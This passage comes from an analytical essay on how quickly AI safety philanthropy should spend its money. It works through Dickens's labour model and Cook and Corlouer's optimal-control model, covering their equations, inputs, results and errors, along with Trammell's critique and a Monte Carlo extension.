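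Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that a draft by MacAskill put a large donor's spending at about 5% of the current budget by the end of 2029. Carol N proposes 30% to 50%. Ignoring growth in the fund, that is roughly 1.5% a year compared with 10% to 18%. She argues that new organisations need calendar time to find good work and earn trust, and that handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve alignment comes close to letting AI take over. MacAskill concedes that his case might fail if philanthropy can only grow through slow, real-world learning. Carol N also traces part of the disagreement to values. MacAskill thinks that the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in quality, so spending to steer towards the better ones could matter more than spending to prevent extinction. A funder who cares mainly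 about survival has much less reason to wait.

### The same program with people in place of money

Alex HT, another commenter on Dickens's 2021 essay, thought the field lacked people more than money and asked how the model would apply to labour. Dickens objected that nobody can save labour for later. When Alex HT explained that he meant recruiting more people to work on AI, Dickens agreed that this resembles investment and tried it in his program.

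He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour capacity it needed, that capacity-building returned 20% a year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. Under these assumptions, the best schedule puts everyone on capacity-building until 2050 and about 30% of each decade's labour on research after that. This works because capacity, compounding at 20% a year, grows about 200-fold by 2050, from 1% of the requirement to twice the requirement.

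Dickens objected that this version treats people who do research as used up, like money spent, when in fact they go on working for decades. He changed one line of the program so that labour spent on research shrinks by 3% a year, to allow for people retiring or quitting, while labour spent on capacity-building still grows by 20% a year. The schedule hardly changed. It has three decades of nothing but capacity-building, then about 30% of labour on research in each decade from 2050 to 2080, then almost nothing but capacity-building again. The effect is small because capacity-building labour grows so fast. A decade with 30% of people on research multiplies the workforce by 4.3 in the first version and by 4.6 in the second. Dickens added that he was not sure he was modelling the idea correctly.

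His doubt is reasonable, and the growth rate is more doubtful than the retirement rate. A field cannot easily grow by 20% a year for three decades, particularly if everyone is recruiting and nobody is doing the research that recruits are supposed to learn. The schedule also means that if AGI arrives before 2050, which has a 50% probability, the field will have done no safety research. The schedule is still optimal in the model because a field with 1% of the necessary people would almost certainly fail anyway in the first decade or two. A planner who thinks the requirement might be much smaller, or the growth much slower, would start some research well before 2050.

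## Cook and Corlouer's model: money, research, influence and the chance of success

Cook and Corlouer's model, published in October 2022, treats all AI safety donors as one funder who wants the highest chance that AGI goes well. The funder buys both research and influence and can change the rate of spending at any moment, whereas the funder in Dickens's 2021 program buys only research and decides how much to buy once a decade. Users can define "well" as, for example, avoiding an existential catastrophe or building AI that shares human values. They enter their own numbers in a Python notebook with about 40 inputs.

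Research is the ability to make AGI go well, given full control over the system. It includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models ready for use. Influence is the degree of control over how other people develop AGI, through personal connections or laws. Both are stocks, measured in rough units of useful effort. Cook later pointed out that the model has no separate stock of labour.

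### The money equation

Let M be the money left, in millions of dollars, and let x_R and x_I be yearly spending on research and influence. Then

change in M per year = r(t) × M − x_R − x_I

Here r(t) covers more than investment returns, because the funder can also persuade new people to earn money and give it away. Cook and Corlouer estimate that the money committed to effective altruism, the movement to which many AI safety donors belong, grew from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in mid-2022. They give the growth rate as 21% a year, though these figures imply about 18% over seven years. In their model, r starts at 20%, falls to about 10% after ten years, and approaches 8.5%, their figure for the historical return on shares in large American companies.

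Cook and Corlouer start their model with $4 billion. They take a total of $32.3 billion, suppose that about 15% of it is for AI risk, and round the result down. The total includes $8.2 billion held by Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), $17 billion held by the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, and $7.1 billion from others. AI had received a smaller share of Open Philanthropy's grants, roughly 10% (about $157 million of $1.5 billion). Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, went bankrupt the following month, in November 2022, and without his fortune the same method gives about $2.3 billion.

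### Two stocks that grow and fade

Research grows with spending and slowly loses its value:

change in R per year = x_R^η_R × R^α_R − λ_R × R

The returns exponent η_R is 0.3, so the most productive fifth of a year's research spending accounts for about 60% of the progress. The exponent α_R sets how existing research affects the price of more. If it is positive, research gets cheaper as the field grows, for example because people have split the work into parts that many can do at once. If it is negative, research gets more expensive, for example because progress depends on a few hard problems or newcomers need longer to catch up. Cook and Corlouer were unsure which effect is stronger and set α_R to 0.

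The default fading rate λ_R is 3% a year. Cook and Corlouer base it on a guess that between 1% and 30% of today's research on large language models would still be useful if AGI came only in 2050. Over the 28 years to 2050, that is a loss of 4% to 16% a year, but they divide by 38 years and get 3% to 12%. At 3% a year, 43% of today's research would still be useful in 2050, which is above their guessed range. The default therefore makes sense only if much of the field's work lasts longer than work on current language models.

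The equation for influence has one extra factor, c(t), for competition:

change in I per year = x_I^η_I × I^α_I × c(t) − λ_I × I

The exponent η_I is 0.2, so doubling spending on influence multiplies the gain by 1.15. Cook and Corlouer chose a low value because the price of influence varies widely. One community organiser costs about $100,000 a year, while investing in an AI company to affect its decisions might cost $100 million. They set α_I to 0.3, so doubling the stock of influence makes each year's spending 1.23 times as productive. They reason that a trusted organisation gets access that others don't, although its best opportunities may run out and its growing power may make people suspicious. Influence fades at 25% a year, much faster than research does.

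The factor c(t) reduces how much influence a given amount of money buys as more groups compete for the attention of AI developers. It falls along an S-shaped curve from 1 in 2015 to 0.9 in 2017 and 0.6 in 2022, and eventually levels off at 0.02. The post describes this last value as influence becoming 50 times as expensive, but the increase in the equation is much larger because returns to spending diminish so quickly. At 0.02, a fixed budget buys a fiftieth of what it bought in 2015, and buying the same gain as in 2015 takes 50 to the power 5, or about 300 million, times the money. Spending $100 million a year keeps the stock of influence at about 13 units with c at its 2022 value, but at about 0.1 with c at 0.02. A funder that wants much influence therefore has to buy it early.

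(The post enters fading rates as negative numbers and then also prints a minus sign in the influence equation. Read literally, influence would grow by itself. The equations above use positive rates.)

Cook and Corlouer estimate the funder's starting stocks of research and influence from past spending. They sorted Open Philanthropy's $243.5 million of AI grants since 2015 into $132 million for research and $111 million for influence, and assumed that these were two thirds of all such spending. They guess that research spending began in 2005 and grew by 25% a year, and that influence spending began in 2015 and grew by 40% a year. From this history, the equations above give a present stock of roughly 26 units of research and 7 of influence.

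### Preparedness and the success curve

A formula that economists use for combining labour and machines turns the two stocks into one number, preparedness. Cook and Corlouer call it S, but S already stands for the survival probability here, so write Z instead:

Z = (w × R^ρ + (1 − w) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight w is the relative importance of research, and ρ sets how easily one stock can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the stocks are perfect substitutes and Z is their weighted average. If ρ is very negative, Z depends almost entirely on the scarcer stock. Cook and Corlouer take w = 0.6 and ρ = 0.3 because they think the problem is mainly technical but nobody can solve it in practice without influencing AI developers.

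With these values, 100 units of each stock give a preparedness of 100, and 150 units of research with 50 of influence give almost exactly the same. But 200 units of research with no influence give only 36, compared with 120 if the stocks were perfect substitutes. A moderate imbalance therefore reduces preparedness only a little, while neglecting one stock entirely reduces it a lot. The present stocks of 26 units of research and 7 of influence give a preparedness of about 17.

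The chance that AGI goes well, if it arrives now, is a logistic function of preparedness:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (Z − Z0)))

Z0 is the preparedness at which the chance of success is one half, and l is the steepness of the curve. The post's main formula omits the "1 /", which would make every chance greater than 100%, but its simplified version has the correct form.

Users don't enter Z0 directly. They enter the chance of success if AGI arrived this year, and the steepness, and these fix Z0. If the chance today is 10%, preparedness has to rise by ln(9)/l to reach one half. The post compares three levels of difficulty:

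| Difficulty | Chance of success today | Steepness l | Extra preparedness needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| Medium | 10% | 0.1 | 22 |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 |

With these settings, the hard case starts lower and has a flatter curve, so each unit of preparedness adds less to the chance of success.

The chance of success entered into the model should be the chance in cases where the work can change the outcome. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI goes well whatever anyone does and a 30% chance that it goes badly whatever anyone does. If Q is the chance of success in the remaining 50% of cases, the overall chance is 0.2 + 0.5 × Q. The schedule that maximises Q also maximises the overall chance, so the cases where the work makes no difference don't change which schedule is best.

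### Spending after the alarm

The model can include a fire alarm. Cook and Corlouer guess that it would give half a year's warning, because they think a less careful company would be about that far behind a leading company that had built AGI and was holding it back out of caution. They expect the funder to be able to spend only a tenth of its remaining funds in that time, because some of the money may be hard to turn into cash, transactions take time and the funder may doubt that the alarm is real.

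During the alarm, the funder spends at a constant rate and neither stock fades. This makes the final stocks easy to calculate, and the success curve uses them in place of R and I. Cook and Corlouer think money would probably achieve less in this period, because people may panic, the useful work may happen only inside secured laboratories, and researchers may care less about pay. They therefore lower the returns exponents to 0.05 for research and 0.1 for influence. They also assume that further research and influence cost less when more of each already exists. Money could instead achieve more during the alarm, since everyone would know what AGI looks like and could carry out plans made earlier.

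If half of $400 million (a tenth of $4,000 million) goes to research over six months, the research stock rises from 26 to about 28. Ten times the money would buy only 12% more new research, because 10 to the power 0.05 is 1.12. The post's main results exclude the alarm. A funder who includes it should enter a forecast for the date of the alarm instead of the date of AGI.

### The score and the forecast

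The funder chooses x_R and x_I at every date to make this score as high as possible:

U = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t. For each possible date, the score multiplies the probability that AGI arrives then by the chance that it goes well, and discounts the result at d = 2% a year. The rate d can represent the risk of other catastrophes and the chance that somebody else solves the problem first, although Cook and Corlouer consider d a poor way to represent outside research.

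The AGI forecast is a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the number of years until AGI follows a bell curve. A bell curve is defined by its centre and width (standard deviation), so users need to give only two points. Suppose a user gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and 75% by 2060, which are 18 and 38 years after 2022. The centre is the natural logarithm of 18, or 2.89. The natural logarithm of 38 is 3.64, and the 75% point on any bell curve lies 0.674 widths above the centre. The width is therefore (3.64 − 2.89) / 0.674, or about 1.11.

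The choice of points matters even when the median stays the same. Cook and Corlouer cite October 2022 forecasts from the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2072. Each pair of these points gives a different curve. The table shows the post's own three forecasts, then the three fits to Metaculus.

| Points given | Median | Chance of AGI by 2025 | Chance of AGI after 2100 |
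|---|---|---|---|
| 25% by 2027, 50% by 2030 | 2030 | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 50% by 2040, 75% by 2060 | 2040 | 5% | 9% |
| 50% by 2050, 75% by 2075 | 2050 | 1% | 14% |
| Metaculus: 2030 and 2040 | 2040 | 7% | 11% |
| Metaculus: 2040 and 2072 | 2040 | 12% | 17% |
| Metaculus: 2030 and 2072 | 2042 | 8% | 16% |

Four of these curves have a median of 2040 or close to it, but their chance of AGI within three years ranges from 5% to 12%. One width controls both tails, so a user who sets the notebook to allow for very late AGI also raises the chance that it comes very soon. The curve also starts at zero, and even the 2030 forecast gives only a 0.14% chance of AGI in the first year, so a user who thinks AGI could arrive within months can't express that.

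### How uncertain the inputs are

Corlouer doesn't necessarily share Cook's guesses. For most of them, the post gives a 90% range.

| Input | Guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $4,000 million | $1,000 million to $15,000 million |
| Growth of money at the start | 20% a year | 5% to 40% |
| Long-run growth of money | 8.5% a year | 3% to 15% |
| Discount rate d | 2% a year | 0.5% to 5% |
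| Returns exponent for research | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Returns exponent for influence | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Effect of existing research on its price (α_R) | 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
| Effect of existing influence on its price (α_I) | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 |
| Fading of research | 3% a year | 1% to 20% |
| Fading of influence | 25% a year | 15% to 300% |
| Lowest value of c | 0.02 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Length of the alarm | 6 months | 1 month to 2 years |
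| Share of money spendable in the alarm | 10% | 1% to 50% |

Some of these ranges are very wide. Influence could halve in less than three months or take nearly five years to do so. Doubling the stock of research doubles what a year's spending buys if α_R is 1, but cuts it to about a third if α_R is −1.5. The starting pot is also out of date, since Coefficient Giving expected to grant $1 billion for AI safety in 2026, a quarter of the whole pot.

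### How the program finds a schedule

Ramsey's condition gave a formula when the hazard was constant and the success curve was straight. Cook and Corlouer's model has no such formula, so they use optimal control, the mathematics of steering a changing system towards the best result. The Russian mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his students worked out its central principle in 1956 and first used it to maximise a rocket's final speed.

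The method assigns each stock a value at each date, called its costate or shadow price. The shadow price of research in 2030, v_R, is how much one more unit of research in 2030 would add to the score. Money and influence have shadow prices v_M and v_I. Because these values already account for the future, the funder can use them to judge spending at each moment without considering the whole future again.

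For each date, the method adds what the funder gains at once to the value of the changes in the stocks. This sum is called the Hamiltonian:

H = Q × p × e^(−dt) + v_M × (change in M) + v_R × (change in R) + v_I × (change in I)

The best schedule has to meet conditions on spending, on how prices change, and on the final date. On spending, a little more or less research or influence must leave H unchanged. For research this means

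v_R × η_R × x_R^(η_R − 1) × R^α_R = v_M

The left side is the value of the research that one more dollar buys, and the right side is the value of saving that dollar. A matching equation holds for influence, so the last dollar is worth the same whether the funder spends it on research, spends it on influence or saves it.

Each shadow price changes over time at minus the rate at which H rises with the corresponding stock. (The post omits the minus sign.) Without a fire alarm, the price of money falls at the growth rate r. If money grows by 10% a year, a dollar today must be worth the same as $1.10 next year, because the funder can turn one into the other. The price of research falls as possible arrival dates pass, since research can no longer help on those dates.

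The model ends in 2100, when research and influence have a shadow price of zero and no money is left. This end date makes the problem solvable, but it leaves out the 9% of probability in the 2040 forecast and the 14% in the 2050 forecast that fall after 2100.

The solution consists of six curves, one for each of the three stocks and three prices. The starting stocks are known but the starting prices aren't, so the curves can't be calculated forward from 2022. At the end, only the money and two of the prices are known, and all three are zero. Cook and Corlouer solve this boundary-value problem with solve_bvp, a routine in the scientific software library SciPy. It starts from a rough guess of all six curves, measures how far they are from satisfying the equations and matching the known start and end values, and adjusts them together until the errors are very small.

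A schedule that passes every test may still not be the best, because the tests only show that small changes don't help. With an S-shaped success curve, several schedules can pass, and some may be better than others. Suppose a funder has 100 to divide between two possible arrival dates, with a 55% chance of the early one and a 45% chance of the late one. Work done for the early date has lost all its value by the late one, and the chance of success is a logistic curve that is steepest at a spending of 80. Spending everything for the early date gives a 48% chance of success, and spending everything for the late date gives 40%. An even split gives only 5%, because neither date gets enough.

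When a program starts near the late plan, every small shift of money towards the early date makes the result worse, so the program never reaches the better plan. It can also get stuck near the even split, at the worst division, because small shifts there change nothing. Cook and Corlouer ran further searches to avoid getting stuck, but they acknowledge that the notebook doesn't always find the best schedule.

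### One year by hand

Turning off most of the features leaves a version with only money and research. Cook and Corlouer give it as

change in M per year = r × M − x

change in R per year = x^η

U = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of p(t) / (1 + e^(−l × (R − R0))) dt

Cook and Corlouer run their model with r = 10%, η = 0.3 and a pot of $4,000 million. The example below adds the 2040 forecast and the medium difficulty. Only the distance between the starting level of research and the midpoint R0 matters, so the example starts research at zero and sets R0 to 22. The funder begins with a simple plan of spending $400 million at the end of every year, which equals the fund's annual growth.

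In the first year, the fund grows to $4,400 million, and spending $400 million brings it back to $4,000 million. Research rises by 400^0.3, or 6.03 units. If this research counts for AGI arriving in the same year, the chance of success rises from 10% to 1 / (1 + e^(1.59)), or 17%. Under the forecast, AGI has a 0.45% chance of arriving in the first year, so that year adds 0.08 percentage points to the score.

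Most of the benefit comes later, and the shadow price of research measures it. It is the sum, over all years, of the chance that AGI arrives that year multiplied by the amount one more unit of research would add to the chance of success. In year 4, for example, the chance of arrival is 3.4% and one more unit adds 2.5 percentage points, which gives 0.085 points. The total for a unit made in the first year is 0.42 points. At a spending level of $400 million, the last million buys 0.0045 units and so adds 0.0019 points, or 0.19 points per $100 million.

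The same calculation works for later years, except that saved money has time to grow. Each figure in the last column is for $100 million of today's money, saved until that year and then spent.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives | Chance that it goes well | Value of one unit of research, in points | Value of $100 million of today's money, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 17% | 0.42 | 0.19 |
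| 2 | 1.9% | 27% | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 2.9% | 40% | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 3.4% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 3.7% | 69% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 3.7% | 81% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 3.5% | 93% | 0.05 | 0.04 |

In the best plan, the last column would show the same figure in every year. Here it is highest in years 2 and 3 and then falls quickly, so the funder should move money from year 6 and later into the first few years. This would lower the early figures and raise the later ones, because returns diminish. Waiting from year 1 to year 2 is slightly worthwhile, because the money grows by 10% and AGI is very unlikely in the first year under the log-normal curve. A forecast with a larger chance of AGI in the first year would remove this reason to wait.

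Under the full formula for preparedness, the chance of success in year 8 would be about 42% rather than 93%, given the same 48 units of new research and influence held at today's 7 units.

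## What Cook and Corlouer's model recommends, and where it fails

Cook and Corlouer solved their model for three forecasts and three levels of difficulty. For each of the nine cases, they report the average share of the remaining money that the best schedule spends each year between 2022 and 2030 on research and influence combined. They also compare the best schedule's score with that of a funder who spends 4% a year forever, half on research and half on influence.

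| Median date of AGI | Difficulty | Average yearly spending, 2022–2030 | Gain in score over a constant 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Easy | 25% | 37.6% |
| 2030 | Medium | 30% | 39.3% |
| 2030 | Hard | 35% | 12.3% |
| 2040 | Easy | 18% | 18.4% |
| 2040 | Medium | 12% | 14.9% |
| 2040 | Hard | 8% or 6% | 5.85% |
| 2050 | Easy | 15% | 11.8% |
| 2050 | Medium | 10% | 12.0% |
| 2050 | Hard | 5%, 6.5% or 9% | 1.55% |

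In 2022, the three dates were 8, 18 and 28 years away. A funder who still expects AGI in 2030 now has about half as long to wait as the funder in the table's first three rows, and no row covers a wait that short.

The post gives conflicting figures for the hard cases. One passage gives about 8% for 2040 and 5% for 2050, and another gives 6.5% for 2050. A third gives 6% for 2040 and 9% for 2050, which would mean that the funder with more time should spend faster. Those last two figures were probably swapped by mistake, since reversing them brings them close to the others. The safest reading is that both hard cases fall between 5% and 9%.

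As a rule of thumb, Cook and Corlouer suggest spending 5 to 10 points less for each extra decade before AGI, unless safety is hard. Their figures fit this poorly. In the medium case, spending falls by 18 points when the median AGI date moves from 2030 to 2040, but by only 2 points when it moves from 2040 to 2050. Recommended spending depends heavily on whether AGI is likely within about ten years, and much less on whether it is 18 or 28 years away.

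The gains in the last column are relative, so a score of 0.30 against 0.26 is a 15% gain. They are lower bounds within the model, because the program may have missed a better schedule and because the 4% funder keeps scoring after 2100 while the other funder does not. The post's summary still overstates the gain over the community's likely spending. It gives a range of 15% to 50%, but six of the nine cases fall below that range and the largest gain is 39.3%. The discussion gives about 30% for the medium case with a 2040 median, but the table gives 14.9%.

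In the hard case with a 2030 median, the best schedule does 15% better than spending exactly what the fund earns, but only 12.3% better than spending 4% a year. Oddly, this implies that spending 4% does slightly better than spending the fund's growth, which starts at 20%, even though the best rate is 35%. An S-shaped curve can produce this result, since a middling rate may be too low to move up the curve soon and too high to let the fund grow, but it could equally be an error.

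Cook and Corlouer estimate that the AI risk community was spending at most 3% a year. They guess that Open Philanthropy had reserved a sixth of its $17.8 billion for AI, and the $80 million it spent on AI risk in 2021 is just under 3% of that. If it had reserved only a tenth, in line with its past grants, its rate was already 4.5%. At that rate, the conclusion that the community was spending too slowly still holds for most of the nine cases, but not clearly for the hard case with a 2050 median.

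### Why difficulty works in both directions

A harder problem raises the best spending rate when AGI is near (from 25% to 35%) and lowers it when AGI is far away (from 18% to 8%, and from 15% to about 5%).

If the funder knew the date of AGI, the best schedule would be the one that gives the most preparedness on that date, whatever the difficulty. Difficulty matters because the date is uncertain, and the funder has to decide which dates to prepare for. An extra unit of preparedness is worth most on dates when the field is on the steep part of the success curve. The table shows how many percentage points one more unit adds to the chance of success under each of the post's three curves.

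| Preparedness added since 2022 | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 20 units | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 60 units | almost 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

In the easy case, the field starts on the steep part of the curve. The funder buys the valuable first units quickly on any forecast, then has less reason to hurry as the curve flattens, so when AGI is near, spending is lower than in the other two cases.

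In the hard case, the first units are worth very little until the field has bought dozens more. A funder with decades to wait does better to let its money grow before spending it, because at the model's growth rates unspent money nearly quadruples in ten years. With a median AGI date of 2030, there is no time for this. About three quarters of the probability falls before 2035, so money kept for the 2040s would usually come too late. The funder is also still far from the point where returns level off, so every extra unit helps.

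This reasoning assumes the funder can reach the steep part. If no amount of spending this century would get there, Cook and Corlouer advise spending at a steadier rate.

### Changing one input at a time

Cook and Corlouer then varied one input at a time, holding the rest at their best guesses. Some of the changes have the effect the simpler models would suggest. Raising the discount rate from 2% to 5% speeds up spending, and lowering it to 0.5% slows spending down. Raising the returns exponents, from 0.3 to 0.45 for research and from 0.2 to 0.3 for influence, also speeds up spending.

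In Cook and Corlouer's model, a higher return on the funder's money is a reason to spend faster, whereas in the two-period example and in the constant-hazard rule with η = 0.3 it was a reason to wait. The model recommends slower spending if the pot grows by 10% a year, slowing to 5% within five years, or by only 5% throughout, than if growth starts at 20%. This is probably because the success curve is flat at the top. Once the field is well prepared, further money achieves almost nothing, so a funder who expects to be rich later can spend a larger share now. The constant-hazard rule behaves in the same way when progress has a ceiling. With η = −1, its spending rate is (δ + r) / 2, so each extra percentage point of return adds half a point to the rate. Even in their pessimistic cases, though, Cook and Corlouer find that the funder should spend faster than the pot grows.

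The size of the pot matters too. A funder with $40 billion should spend a much larger share each year than one with $400 million, because the richer funder can go straight for the steep part of the curve while the poorer one has to save up for it. The post gives the score for eight sizes:

| Pot | Score | Relative to $4,000 million |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 0.031 | 0.10 |
| $40 million | 0.044 | 0.14 |
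| $400 million | 0.092 | 0.29 |
| $2,000 million | 0.219 | 0.69 |
| $4,000 million | 0.317 | 1 |
| $4,400 million | 0.332 | 1.05 |
| $6,000 million | 0.386 | 1.22 |
| $40,000 million | 0.668 | 2.11 |

Even a nearly empty pot scores something, since the field already has some research and influence and the chance of success was never zero. An S-shaped curve might suggest that a large pot is worth more than its share, but the scores show no sign of this. Going from $4 million to $400 million adds 0.061, while the same sum added to $4,000 million adds only 0.015. (These scores cannot belong to the 2040 forecast, because with a 2% discount rate even certain success would score only 0.63 under it. They are therefore hard to compare with the nine cases.)

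How easily influence can replace research affects both how fast the funder should spend and how it should divide the money. In the main results, spending is split about evenly between the two, though spending on influence falls faster after 2030 as competition makes influence more expensive. If the two are very poor substitutes (ρ = −10), the current stocks of about 26 units of research and 7 of influence give a preparedness of only 7.7, and more research adds almost nothing. The funder then has to spend fast to build up influence. If they are perfect substitutes, preparedness is already 18.4 and nearly all the money should go to research, which loses value more slowly than influence and has milder diminishing returns.

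One test surprised Cook and Corlouer. Spending should be faster if existing research makes new research cheaper (α_R = 0.5), but also if it makes new research more expensive (α_R = −0.5). They did not explain the second result. Part of the explanation may be that the test changes the price of research today as well as its trend. At a research stock of 26 units, an α_R of 0.5 multiplies this year's research output by five, and an α_R of −0.5 cuts it to a fifth. If research suddenly costs five times as much, the funder may turn to influence, which it has to buy early.

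The default fire alarm (six months' warning and a tenth of the pot) raises the score by 36%, and one with a year's warning and a fifth of the pot raises it by 56%. In the table above, 50% more money raised the score by only 22%, so a short warning appears to be worth more than an extra $2 billion. The alarm also raises the best spending rate before it sounds, although a funder might be expected to save for the emergency.

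### Last-minute progress and the unit of money

Trammell found an error in the alarm part of the model. The relative value of spending before and after the alarm depends on whether the user counts money in dollars, millions or billions.

The trouble arises because the model uses two exponents for the same stock, 0.3 for research before the alarm and 0.05 during it. Lowering the exponent gives a smaller result for numbers above 1 but a larger one for numbers below 1, and whether a sum of money is above or below 1 depends on the unit. Take a funder who spends $400 million in six months, or $800 million a year, and leave out the effect of existing research.

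| Unit of money | Yearly progress before the alarm | Yearly progress during the alarm | Alarm progress as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 469 | 2.8 | 0.6% |
| Millions of dollars | 7.4 | 1.4 | 19% |
| Billions of dollars | 0.94 | 0.99 | 106% |

The same money is almost worthless in the first row and slightly better than ordinary spending in the last. The user cannot correct for a change of unit here by adjusting the success curve. That correction works when a model uses one exponent throughout, because a change of unit then multiplies all research by the same factor.

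The post measures spending in millions of dollars, and in those units the lower exponent does reduce research output. It still gives odd results when spending is very low. During the alarm, spending one dollar a year yields half a unit of research a year, more than a third of what $800 million yields. The funder therefore gets most of the alarm's benefit even without savings, which helps to explain why the alarm gives no reason to save. Existing research also makes spending during the alarm more productive, so the funder gains from having bought research early.

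Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm. That is correct, so this error does not affect the nine cases. But the gains of 36% and 56% would change with the unit, and the finding that an alarm speeds up earlier spending may also be affected. Cook planned to keep the same exponent in both periods and multiply progress during the alarm by a constant k, so that x dollars buy k × x^η. This removes the problem, because a change of unit then affects both periods equally. In a later comment he called the alarm part "subtly problematic" and said he had not computed the results with a corrected version.

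Trammell thought the model had other mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable, though he considered the general approach sound for someone who could direct the whole AI safety budget. He advised anyone who wanted a number to start from this model and check every detail. Cook had not yet worked through the other points when he replied.

### Uncertainty about every input at once

In each of the nine cases, the funder is sure of everything except the date of AGI. In November 2022 Cook extended the model with a Monte Carlo simulation that drops this assumption. It draws nearly all the inputs at random from ranges Cook chose, scores a spending plan in each resulting world, and averages the scores. Investment returns also vary randomly from year to year, so the funder can lose money.

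The best constant spending rate, split evenly between research and influence, is 4% to 6% a year. If the rate can change once, in 2030, the best plan is to spend about 8% a year until then and about 6% afterwards. These rates are far below the 12% in the medium case with a 2040 median, and even further below the 35% at the top of the range.

Some of the gap arises because a single-rate plan must use the same rate in the 2020s and the 2060s, and a high rate soon uses up most of the money. If money grows by 15% a year, a funder who spends 30% a year has 18% of the original sum left after eight years, and one who spends 6% has 186%. The detailed schedules allow heavy spending for a few years and less later. The plan with two rates allows this to a limited extent, and its first rate is indeed higher.

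The extension also lets funders spend after an alarm, with the same returns as before it. Because the exponents match, Trammell's unit problem doesn't arise, and saved money is still useful. Cook expected the best spending rates to be higher if funders couldn't spend after an alarm. This seems to conflict with the earlier test, where adding an alarm sped up spending. Both can be true if an alarm slows spending only when late spending is productive, which it was not with exponents of 0.05 and 0.1.

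Cook used few samples and described the results as preliminary. Without more runs, it is hard to know whether 8% performs differently from 6% or 10%. He also had an optimiser choose a separate spending rate for each of four successive periods, but warned readers not to take that result too seriously.

In the extension, the baseline used to measure the gains in the nine cases, a constant 4% a year, is within the best range for constant plans. A funder with no firm view of the inputs would therefore lose little by spending 4% to 6% a year. Spending more than 10% makes sense only if the funder is confident that AGI is near or that the problem is fairly easy. The extension still favours spending faster than the 3% a year that Cook and Corlouer thought the community was spending, but at most two or three times faster, whereas the headline figures imply up to twelve times.

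### Too few projects, or harmful ones

One commenter on the post felt sure that lowering the bar for grants that much would be a terrible idea, and concluded that something in the model had to be wrong. Asked which part, the commenter suspected that much higher spending would do harm, for example by giving the community a reputation for wasting money, and also wondered whether funders were already paying for every project that looked worthwhile.

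The model excludes both possibilities because it assumes progress of x^0.3, which rises with every dollar. There is always another project to fund, slightly worse than the last, and none does damage. If good projects instead ran out at $200 million a year, a funder with $4 billion who spent 12% of it would waste more than half of that $480 million, and the best rate in that year would be 5%.

Later spending suggests that any such ceiling increases over time. Open Philanthropy's spending rose from $80 million in 2021 to $400 million by 2025. These totals don't show how good the funded projects were, or that the field could have used $400 million well in 2022.

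Cook and Corlouer acknowledge a related limit, which is that they hold the returns exponents constant but expect them to improve as grantmakers start new projects and hire more people to judge applications. If returns improve over time, the funder should save some money for later, but not the money needed to bring about the improvement. They suggest letting the exponent change over the years. In the main model, that would bring back Trammell's unit problem, because this year's research and next year's would have different exponents. A multiplier that changes over time would be safer.

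### Research by others, and a date that spending could move

The model assumes that the funder pays for all safety research. Cook and Corlouer consider this probably its biggest weakness, especially for people who expect AGI late, since universities and companies will do safety research in the meantime. They suggest two rough fixes. Research could grow on its own in proportion to the existing stock, but the stock would then grow explosively. Or the user could raise the discount rate to account for others solving the problem, but this treats their solution as arriving without warning, when funders would see it coming.

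Cook and Corlouer argue that leaving out other people's research matters little if others do almost none, because the funder can ignore it, or if they do a great deal, because the funder's schedule then makes no difference. Most of the interesting cases lie between these extremes, where outside research could make saving either more or less attractive. If outsiders add two units of preparedness a year in the medium case, they have added 20 units after ten years. A further unit is then worth 2.5 points instead of 0.9, which makes it more attractive to save money for the 2030s. After thirty years they have added 60 units, a further unit is worth only 0.2 points, and money saved for the 2050s is nearly useless. Better modelling of outside research would probably move spending towards the middle years.

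The model also assumes that spending does not change the date of AGI, although some influence spending aims to delay it, for example through laws that slow the development of more capable AI. In the simplified example with a 2040 median and $400 million of research spending a year, the chance of success was 55% if AGI came in year 4 and 69% if it came in year 5. A one-year delay would therefore add 14 percentage points, far more than a year's research spending adds at the margin. Cook and Corlouer expected spending to have too little effect on the date to change the results much, especially if AGI comes early. If they are wrong, more than half the money should go to influence, and it should be spent early because influence gets more expensive as competition grows.

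### When AI does the research

AI systems may soon do much of the safety research themselves. Cook and Corlouer treat capabilities and safety research as independent, an assumption they expected to have no large effect. A user who disagrees can turn on the model's fire alarm and set high returns to spending during it. Cook later described this as a crude way to represent automated research, suitable if automated science comes directly and predictably before AGI. The default settings instead assume that money will achieve very little in the last months before AGI.

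If AI makes research cheaper, money saved until then buys more of it. In the two-period example, let each later dollar buy m times as much research labour as a dollar does now. Later progress becomes (m × y)^0.3, and the condition for the best split becomes

(y / x)^0.7 = (1 − q) × (1 + r) × m^0.3

Each cell gives the amount to spend now out of 100, assuming a 7% return. The probability q is now the chance that the saved money comes too late for any reason, including an AI takeover before anyone can use the cheap research.

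| Research labour that a later dollar buys | 10% chance that the money comes too late | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same as now | 53 | 72 |
| 10 times as much | 30 | 49 |
| 100 times as much | 14 | 27 |

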